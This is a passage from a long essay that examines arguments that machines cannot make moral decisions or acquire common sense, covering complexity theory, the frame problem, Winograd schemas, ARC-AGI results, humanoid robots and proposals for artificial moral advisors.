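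A time limit guarantees a decision, but not a good one, and Passamonti might reply that falling back on a default isn't deciding at all. But he assumes, without proof, that a human operator in the same position "would always decide on a new action", and he counts carrying on with the current action as a decision. People freeze in emergencies and run out of time. If carrying on counts as a decision when a person does it, it is hard to see why a machine's default should not. The drone's real fault is that it keeps flying towards the target while it computes, and its designers could fix that by making it abort unless it has reconfirmed the strike.

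Passamonti also concedes that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions. So the theorem doesn't identify any moral question that the machine cannot answer.

People can't solve the halting problem either. A short program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that this program would never stop, and nobody concluded from the delay that they were incapable of moral decisions.

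*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) discusses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from whether a program stops to almost any other feature of what it computes. The theorem implies that no program can check, for every program, whether that program will ever give a forbidden answer. As with Turing's result, engineers can still prove things about programs that they designed with the proof in mind.

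### The cost of computing the right thing to do

A machine that is certain to finish may still take far too long. Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, asked how much computation the main moral theories demand, and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible". His reasoning comes down to this:

1. A perfect moral machine would always find the exact answer that its moral theory prescribes.
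2. Under each of the main theories, finding the exact answer is intractable in general, and sometimes impossible in principle.
3. Every machine has limited time.

Most of the argument concerns premise 2. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n², and intractable if the number grows faster, for example by doubling with each added item.

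Under consequentialism, an agent should bring about the best outcome. Suppose a care robot finds an old man on the floor and can call an ambulance, unlock the front door, fetch a blanket or phone his daughter. To choose the best single action, it compares four outcomes. But an ambulance does more good if the crew can get in, so the robot should compare every set of one or more actions, of which there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15. The order can matter too. There are 4 plans with one action, 4 × 3 = 12 with two, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 with three and another 24 with all four, for a total of 64.

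| Available actions | Ordered plans of one or two actions | Sets of any size, ignoring order | Ordered plans of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that assessed a billion plans a second would need about 210 years for the last figure in the table. If the robot plans only two steps ahead and then looks again, it never has to compare more than 400 plans. It may miss the best plan, but it still gets the man an ambulance.

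These figures assume that the robot can look up how good the results of each plan would be, but in reality it has to predict them. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events affect the probability of which others. Calculating the probabilities in an arbitrary network, even approximately, is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that most theorists believe have no fast general method. However, there is a fast exact method for networks that form a simple chain, and a fast approximate one for networks without probabilities very close to zero.

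Some problems become harder when the world changes while the agent is deciding. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and the manager must decide which children to watch while the others get up to mischief. In its general form this problem is intractable, and so is finding a solution guaranteed to be close to the best, yet people still run kindergartens.

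Duty-based ethics seems to require less computation, because a machine can compare an action with a list of rules. If it had the right rule for every situation, it could look up the answer in one step, but someone would have to supply all those rules, and the machine would have to recognise which situation it was in. Stenseke considers the golden rule as an alternative. A machine that considers how each action would affect everyone's preferences must make one check per action, per preference, per person. With two actions, five preferences and eight billion people, that is 80 billion checks. A fast computer could do these in minutes, but the obstacle is finding out what all those people prefer.

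The computation becomes hard when the rules themselves have to be justified by how well things would go if everyone followed them. The machine then has to find a set of strategies that nobody would gain by abandoning and that also gives the largest total benefit, which is NP-hard. Working out what other agents believe also takes a lot of computation. If a machine considers four models of each other agent, and reasons four levels deep about what they think it thinks, it has to solve 4⁴ = 256 planning problems, each intractable in general. Stenseke cites an analysis of many experimental games in which human players went only about one and a half levels deep on average.

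Virtue ethics is about character, and most of that is difficult to put in mathematical terms. Stenseke therefore looks at one thing that any virtuous agent must be able to do, which is to learn from experience. Suppose that a machine has a million candidate rules for recognising courageous acts, one of which is correct. A standard result in learning theory gives the number of labelled examples it needs as

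(1/ε) × ln(H/δ),

where H is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate it can tolerate and δ is the risk of ending up with a worse rule than that. For an error rate of 5% and a risk of 1%, this comes to 20 × ln(100,000,000), or about 370 examples. This is a modest number, although it assumes that future cases resemble the examples. The costly part is finding a rule that fits them, which is NP-hard for several quite simple families of rules. In practice, machine learning has done much better than such results would suggest, and Stenseke notes that theorists lack a good explanation. He thinks the deeper difficulty is to justify the moral assumptions that designers have to build in.

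So premise 2 is well supported, given the widely held but unproved conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. But how much the conclusion matters depends on the word "perfect" in premise 1. Stenseke chose exact answers partly because they are easier to compare, and he acknowledges that intractability may not matter when there are few options. He advises developers to aim for the best that limited resources allow. Many consequentialists, including Bentham and Mill, meant their principle as the standard that makes actions right, not as a procedure to go through before each action, and one can meet that standard fairly well by using rules of thumb.

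Limited resources can even help. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the game is repeated, perfectly rational players who know the number of rounds will betray each other in every one. Players whose memories are too small to count to the last round can end up cooperating.

### Learning to behave like a person

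Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made the most recent and most ambitious of these arguments in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claimed to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on data. They accept that human thought may be computation, and even that a program that behaves like a person might run quickly, but they deny that anyone could find such a program.

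They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. She draws examples of what people did in various situations from a source D, and must find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour would look human. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) may be small, but they must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This means the engineer only has to succeed occasionally, with a program that does slightly better than chance.

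The argument that this is intractable runs as follows:

1. To create human-like AI from data, an engineer must solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour.
2. Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could also quickly tell data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts noticeably better than chance.
3. There is no fast way to tell these apart, as the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022.

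To prove premise 2, one gives the learning method the data to be classified as if it were a record of human behaviour, then tests the resulting program on fresh data. The data was predictable if and only if the program does better than chance.

Guerzhoy's objection applies to the words "as if it were a record of human behaviour". D means real human behaviour in premise 1 but any quickly sampled source in premise 2, and the appendix to the proof requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution". A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on Hirahara's data, in which case it could not be used to classify that data. The proof does establish that some efficiently computable patterns are too hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

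Van Rooij and colleagues think their result underestimates the real difficulty, because their engineer has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Those assumptions make her task easier than the real one, but requiring her method to cope with every source of data makes it harder, so the result doesn't set a minimum difficulty for the real task.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains the hard patterns, since people can follow any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads, because human working memory is small. People write down the intermediate steps of long calculations, and if the data include these steps, the pattern may become much easier to learn.

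A further problem, which doesn't depend on the details of the proof, is Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing AI systems fail even the low standard in their definition. In typed conversation, the behaviours are strings of letters. Almost no random string is something a person might say in reply to a question, so a program that often writes sensible replies, as chatbots do, beats chance by a wide margin. Success with conversations of one length can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but it is strong evidence that ordinary human conversation is not one of the hard cases.

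Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such examples that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests have revealed many differences between AI systems and people. But if every apparent success only shows that the test was too easy, it is unclear what observation could count against the claim. The differences also matter less for general AI than for cognitive science, because a model of the mind ought to make the same mistakes as people, whereas general AI only has to be able to do the same tasks.

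Some psychologists have since cited the theorem as a reason not to use AI systems in place of human participants in experiments. There may be good reasons for that policy, but this argument still has the gap that Guerzhoy identified.

### Worst cases and human limits

Finding the shortest route through a long list of addresses is NP-hard, but delivery companies plan routes every day using methods that give good results for the addresses they have. Likewise, the statement that defeats a formal system and the program that defeats a halting checker are both constructed to do so, and neither resembles a question someone would bring to a moral adviser. Hardness results for approximation are stronger, since they rule out even a guarantee of coming close. But they too concern guarantees over all possible cases, and a method without such a guarantee can still do well on nearly every case that comes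 up.

It is also hard to derive a difference between people and machines from theorems that apply to both. People cannot prove their own consistency or solve the halting problem, and they do not compare 10¹⁸ plans before helping someone up. Children learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples, so the task cannot be intractable for every learner. Children are probably born with brains that suit it. If so, the right starting point makes the task feasible, and no theorem shows that engineers cannot find one for machines.

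## Common sense, talking and walking: abilities once said to be out of reach

People doubted that machines would do things like follow a conversation or unload a dishwasher because programmers had tried for decades and kept failing, and because a few philosophers thought they could explain why. There is no mathematical proof that machines cannot do these things.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to program computers in mathematical logic, described the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* introduces it with a program that has two rules: painting a thing gives it a new colour, and moving a thing gives it a new position. A red object is in the house. The program paints it blue and then moves it into the garden. Anyone would say the object is still blue, but this doesn't follow from the rules, because they don't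 state that moving a thing leaves its colour unchanged.

The programmer can add a rule that moving a thing doesn't affect its colour, and another that painting it doesn't affect its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 such rules. A single rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary would be better. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion, and the rule has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour. Logicians eventually devised systems that allow for exceptions, and this narrow version of the problem is more or less solved.

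Philosophers were more interested in how anyone knows which facts are relevant. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is, but not its records of the room temperature or the teapot. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that knows a few hundred facts can check them all, but one that knew as much as a person does could hardly do so every time it moved an arm. It would have to check only the relevant facts, and which facts are relevant depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, and that the shelf is bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. So it needs rules for recognising its situation, but those rules have to pick out the relevant features of the situation, which is the same problem.

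The philosopher Daniel Dennett made up a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the trolley holding the battery, but the bomb is on the trolley too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has finished proving that moving the trolley won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still sitting outside the room, ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones.

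One reply is that people miss things too, so a machine could use rough rules of thumb and sometimes be wrong. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who pressed the problem hardest, answered that this doesn't explain how to decide what to consider. He thought that, in principle, anything could be relevant to anything. Wallach's question about how a system would recognise a morally significant situation is the same problem applied to ethics.

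### Was Dreyfus right?

Hubert Dreyfus (1965) had made much the same point in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, before the problem had a name. He considered someone betting on a horse, who can usually just look at the horse's age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have had a fight with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Dreyfus argued that people manage because they can keep an open-ended range of possibilities at the edge of their attention without listing them. He said they can also tolerate ambiguity and tell what is essential to a problem. For example, a word's meaning depends partly on the words around it, yet people understand a sentence without first settling the exact meaning of each word.

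Dreyfus concluded that computers would do well at rote association and simple games with exact rules, but would have only limited success at complex games such as chess and Go. He thought they could not handle everyday activities without exact rules, including the use of language, and wrote that machines able to do so "could not be digital computers".

Dreyfus had some good evidence. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program that Simon had helped write. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with little result. Yet Dreyfus lost a game to a chess program in 1967. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016.

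The success of learning systems supports what he said about rules but refutes what he said about computers. Companies got machines to converse by training neural networks on text. Nobody managed it by writing down what speakers know, and the trained networks contain no line of code about goldenrod. In a later article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two schools of AI research. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other, which produced the machines that talk, used statistics and took learning as its model.

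But those machines run on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, but he thought this was no use in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He did not foresee that a very loose imitation of the brain might be enough. He also quoted with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether engineers could design a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". A neural network roughly fits that description, though it is software rather than a new kind of computer.

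Dreyfus wrote that the limit came from the kind of information a digital machine can take in, which was a claim about future programs as well as those of his day. Some of his argument does read as if he were attacking only existing programs, but one couldn't defend all of it that way.

Learning seems to stop the regress in the problem of relevance, because a trained network doesn't consult rules about which rules to consult. But the network can still attend to the wrong facts. When *ProRAC* (2025) tested language models on reasoning about the effects of actions, the models sometimes lost track of an object's state, overlooked indirect effects or ignored the conditions an action requires. The paper relates these errors to the frame problem and two neighbouring problems from classical AI.

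### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that was meant to be easy to mark and hard to cheat. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", followed by the question "What is too large?" Changing "large" to "small" in both sentences changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had used one in his doctoral thesis in 1972. Since the two versions are otherwise identical, a simple rule like choosing the nearest noun gets one right and the other wrong. A program that guesses therefore scores about 50%, while people should score close to 100%.

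*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that most programs did no better than chance at the challenge's only competition, in 2016, and that language models were close to the human level three years later. The 2018 score in the table comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| Date | Best score | Test items |
|---|---|---|
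| 2016 | 58% | 60 similar pronoun problems |
| 2018 | 57.1% | 285 Winograd sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 Winograd sentences |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | 273 Winograd sentences |

Kocijan and colleagues were well placed to judge the result, since they included two of the people who had developed the test and the student behind the 72.5% score. They had expected that a program would need common sense to pass, but later decided they had been wrong. People may use their knowledge of suitcases to work out what "it" refers to, but that doesn't mean a machine has to. Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that the prize would attract clever tricks for this one kind of sentence, and they conceded that he had been right.

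Some models had probably also seen the answers. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that one large public collection of training text contains 58% of the original items. They then rewrote sentences from WinoGrande, a larger test of the same type whose items rarely appear in training text, and every model they tried did worse. The best, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, fell from 78% to 70%. Memorised answers explained little of the drop. However, the models were already old, and the rewriting moved the gap to the end of the sentence, which changed how Gevers and colleagues had to score the answers, so part of the drop may come from the scoring.

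If a machine can pass a test without common sense, passing doesn't show whether it has any. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as answering open-ended questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use AI systems for both every day. The barrier to working out what pronouns refer to was only apparent, but showing the same for common sense in general would take other evidence.

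### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly across repeated trials. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* links the failure to the frame problem, because the question leaves out where the car is and people fill that in without noticing.

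Models fail on many similar questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility among distracting numbers, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models noticed the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. These figures are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in daily use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had got wrong. When asked again without the distracting task, the models could often supply the fact they had overlooked. They often had the knowledge but failed to use it when it mattered, which is what Fodor was worried about.

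A model that always recommends driving will get the car wash question right whether or not it notices the hidden requirement. Li and colleagues therefore paired each question with one in which the requirement doesn't apply, for example because the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The score is how often a model took the cautious option when it was necessary, minus how often it did so when it wasn't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always recommends driving scores 0.

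On 100 such pairs, the human raters scored 0.867. This score is inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs went into the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher, at 0.876, and the other nine models ranged from 0.41 to 0.84. All ten models erred more often by reporting a requirement that wasn't there than by missing one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it reported one in 18% of the cases that had none.

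Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose inner workings can be inspected. Six of them recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. At the shorter distances, the ease of walking seems to have outweighed the need for the car, which should have decided the answer on its own.

Better prompts can help, although it is hard to tell how much. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that one model went from 0% to 85% on the car wash question when the prompt made it reason through the situation in a set order. But only one of the twelve prompt comparisons that Li and colleagues had planned in advance showed an improvement once they scored the questions in pairs. Some of the gain from a better prompt may just come from the model answering "drive" more often.

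### Unfamiliar puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. In the first two versions, each task shows a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to turn a black area yellow if green lines enclose it. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each task is unique and requires only elementary knowledge, and the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Tasks in the second version often combine several rules.

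ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve every game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out a goal among the abilities the games were meant to require.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
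| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The standard and adapted scores differ only because of the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard software lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compresses the record when it gets long. OpenAI had pointed out the effect of these two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the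 first level with the official software, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings enabled.

OpenAI announced the arrival of general AI when it released GPT-6 Astra, citing the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. That standard score is fairer for comparing models, since they all get the same minimal interface. But the adapted score may well be fairer for comparing a model with a person, because the people who played the games did not forget their reasoning between moves. Even 62.7% is far above the scores from March.

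*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, concluded from the gap between those low scores and human performance that AI systems "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". Six months later GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Either it had acquired much of this capability by then, or the gap had never been good evidence that AI systems lacked it.

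The ability isn't confined to one company's largest model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in this year's public competition, where entries had to run offline. The best reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. This is odd for Dreyfus's argument, because a system that learned from data, as he would have expected, now writes explicit rules, which he thought could not capture intelligent behaviour. But he never denied that rules could describe a simple game. Everything that matters in an ARC-AGI game is on the screen, whereas someone betting on a horse race may need to know that a jockey has quarrelled with an owner. The results show that machines can work out unfamiliar rules in a small, closed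 world. The car wash questions are a better test of whether a machine can tell what is relevant, even though they are far easier for people.

### Robots and Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors evolved elaborate brain machinery for them over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning, he thought, is recent and perhaps not so difficult with the right kind of machine.

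The evolutionary age of an ability hasn't been a very good guide to what machines would learn first. Language and chess are both recent, but machines played excellent chess decades before they could hold a conversation. Vision is ancient, but neural networks were already good at classifying photographs in 2012. The supply of data seems to fit the history better. The internet contained vast numbers of sentences and photographs, but nobody had a comparable record of what fingers feel when they button a shirt.

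This is central to the case against humanoid robots made by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) objects that companies are trying to teach robots to use their hands mostly from videos of people doing chores and recordings of people controlling robots remotely, which contain little or no information about touch. The human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch (Fortune, 2025). Someone with numb fingertips can still pick up and light a match, but takes about four times as long. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record them, and that no such tradition exists for touch.

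Brooks doesn't expect robot bodies to improve the way computer chips did. A chip can do the same calculation with ever smaller parts, but a robot that carries a crate has to be strong enough to hold it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as conceding that such robots might eventually become four times cheaper. Walking is also a safety problem. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, so a fall that is harmless in a small demonstration model could badly injure someone standing next to a full-sized one.

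Surgeons may be a counterexample on touch. For years they have stitched tissue by sight, using remote-controlled instruments that give them almost no sense of touch. So good touch sensing is not always necessary for performing delicate work. Brooks could answer that the surgeons first learned about the physical world with hands that could feel, and that a robot may need touch to learn even if it can later do without it. Both positions are plausible, and training robots with and without touch sensors would help decide between them.

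When a robot does something impressive, it matters who is controlling it. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household humanoid priced at 20,000 dollars. For chores the robot couldn't yet do on its own, owners could have a company employee operate it remotely. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried Neo before the launch saw it fetch water and load a dishwasher while a human operator controlled it throughout. The demonstration shows that the robot's arms and hands are good enough for these chores, if slow, but not whether it can do them by itself.

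Factories are easier for robots than homes are, because factory owners can arrange the work to suit the machine. The robotics company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina, over about 1,250 hours. The work was autonomous, but the robots repeated a single task, with the parts arriving in the same place. A home has many tasks, and the objects in it don't stay in fixed places, which helps explain why nobody can yet rely on a robot to do the laundry.

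So dexterity is a barrier today, but Brooks treats it as temporary. He expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, though he doesn't expect them to look like people or like the current models. The barrier would look more serious if robots with good touch sensors and a lot of touch data still failed at chores that remote operators could do with the same hands. If the operators also failed, the problem would be the hands.

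### What may still be missing

Playing chess, working out what pronouns refer to and solving small unfamiliar puzzles all seemed to be barriers for AI, but turned out not to be. Sceptics about AI that works only through a computer now more often point to continual learning and reliability.

Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it. Developers usually stop adjusting a language model's network before they release it, so a model that has worked somewhere for six months has not learned from the work as a new employee would. In 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and has to play the piece without having practised. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) connects continual learning to the frame problem, and argues that an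 AI system could learn what is relevant by continually interacting with its physical or abstract surroundings.

One reply is that notes may be enough. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them, without any change to its network, and did better when it could keep more of its earlier reasoning. Developers can also periodically retrain a model on what it encountered at work. But a game is short, and much of what an experienced nurse or mechanic knows would be hard to put into notes. A fair test would give AI systems and new employees the same job for a year, and let the systems use any form of memory. If the people kept improving but the systems stopped improving after a few weeks, whatever memory they had, this would be good evidence of a barrier for existing methods.

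The worry about reliability is that a system may do something brilliantly and then fail at something easy. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, called GPT-6 Astra a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of its surroundings, an ability he had urged researchers to give AI for years. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". When its successor scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were complaining of failures.

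Small error rates matter a lot in long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins everything, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. The calculation underestimates the success rate of systems that can notice and correct their mistakes, as they often can when they write software and test it. Errors are more worrying when nobody discovers them until later, or at all, as is the case with much moral advice.

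Some evidence suggests that unreliability only appears to be a barrier. On the trick questions of Wu and colleagues, models with better general reasoning scored higher, and newer versions beat older ones. Claude Opus rose from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. If scores on fresh, paired questions about everyday life stopped rising while models kept getting better at everything else, the sceptics would have a much stronger case, though they would still need to explain why the next method should fail too.

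## What a machine counsellor is, and whether any exist

A machine counsellor, unlike a household robot, only has to give advice. Whether any exist depends on the kind of advice they are supposed to give.

### Four kinds of help

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a nursing home. An adviser could help her in four ways:

- **Supply facts.** It could find out what the local homes cost and how often people in his condition have serious falls at home.
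- **Apply her values.** If she has said that his independence matters more to her than his safety, it could work out which arrangement suits that best.
- **Question her.** It could ask whether her father ever said what he wanted, or what she would tell a friend in the same position.
- **Tell her what is right.** It could say that she ought to keep him at home, whatever she valued beforehand.

A good friend might do all of this in one conversation, and a chatbot might do it in one reply, but each kind of help has its own standard of success. The person seeking advice can check the facts and see whether a recommendation fits what she said she cared about. Questions are good if she thinks better after hearing them. But nobody can tell whether the adviser was correct about what is right without knowing what is right.

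*AI Moral Enhancement* uses a coarser division, taken from the philosophers Lara and Deckers. An "exhaustive" system is morally superior to people, so obeying it would make them better. An "auxiliary" system helps a person clarify and keep track of her commitments, but she still makes the decision. A system that tells people what is right is exhaustive if they are meant to obey it, and the other kinds of help are auxiliary.

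Some programs did this sort of work long before chatbots. The philosopher Blay Whitby wrote in *On Computable Morality* (2011) that the use of machines to give moral advice, and even to make moral decisions, was "now under way". *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early example, a program for doctors called MedEthEx. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She scored each possible response against four duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and marked the one she thought right overall. The program then looked for a rule that reproduced all her verdicts, and used it to predict what she would advise in new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed one definite answer for each case. So Whitby's claim was true if predicting one ethicist's verdicts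 on one type of problem counts as moral advice.

### The artificial moral advisor

The best-known design for a machine counsellor comes from *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, by the Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017). The paper starts from the fact that people often fall short of their own standards for mundane reasons. Someone who cares about the environment might throw a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. The proposed software would gather this information, organise it by criteria she had chosen, and report the option that met them best. It would work much like a phone app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby, except that some of the criteria would be moral. An American group, the Humane Eating Project, already had an app that found restaurants serving vegan food, vegetarian food or humanely raised meat.

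Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". In Firth's theory, to call an action right is roughly to say that an observer with certain ideal qualities would approve of it. Critics objected that no human has these qualities, but Giubilini and Savulescu thought a machine could come closer to having them.

| Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral advisor |
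|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that matter given the user's values |
| Can hold all the facts in mind at once | Can process far more of them than a person can |
| Favours nobody in particular | The same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
| Has no passions | The same, though it may advise on which emotions are appropriate |
| Is consistent | Gives the same advice for the same criteria and facts |
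| Is otherwise a normal human | Is not human, but works together with a user who is |

The greatest difference is that Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer. When the advisor tells someone she ought to do something, this is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to do it". A utilitarian and a Catholic could get opposite advice from advisors that were both working properly. The advisor's main job is therefore to apply the user's values and supply the facts that this requires. Finding those facts may be most of the work. Giubilini and Savulescu quote Peter Singer's list of what he would want to know before deciding whether to eat meat: how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and kill them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether the world would have more food without meat. He comes to his moral views only after that.

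Many people have no moral theory, so the advisor would also ask what they consider appropriate in various situations and work out rules from their answers. Unwelcome advice could also make people think. If the advisor tells a utilitarian to give away half her income, she might decide to give a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the state reached when, after such adjustments, someone's principles fit her judgements about cases.

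In places the design goes further and has the advisor tell people what is right. A panel of moral experts would install filters so that it never recommended killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu accepted that this would make the advisor useless in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, such as stealing to save someone from starving. They think moral relativism is mistaken, and they hoped the advisor would eventually help people towards more objective moral views, perhaps even by persuading them. But somebody has to choose the experts and decide which views the advisor promotes, and the user's own values can't determine those choices.

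Knowing a user's values may not be enough, because applying them can also take judgement. A user who cares about animals and fair pay might have to choose between a vegan restaurant that underpays its cooks and a steakhouse that pays them well. Her two criteria don't settle where she should eat. The advisor needs to know how much weight she gives to each, and she may have no idea until she has thought about this particular choice.

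### Dancy and Allen on principles

Jonathan Dancy and Colin Allen discussed this kind of judgement in a public exchange in 2011. Allen assumed that a moral machine would have to follow principles, and Dancy objected that this assumption was "a piece of optional theory". Dancy is a leading defender of moral particularism, the view that a feature that counts in favour of one action may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. For example, the fact that somebody will enjoy an action usually counts in its favour, but not if the action is tormenting a prisoner.

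Dancy required a moral machine only to pick the option that a wise person would pick. It didn't need to have the concept of appropriate behaviour, or to feel regret, as a wise person would, when it had to break one promise to keep a more important one. He still thought that matching a wise person's choices was a lot to ask. Once a jury has decided that a driver was negligent, someone still has to judge whether the driver was to blame and how to respond, and Dancy thought there were no rules for these questions either.

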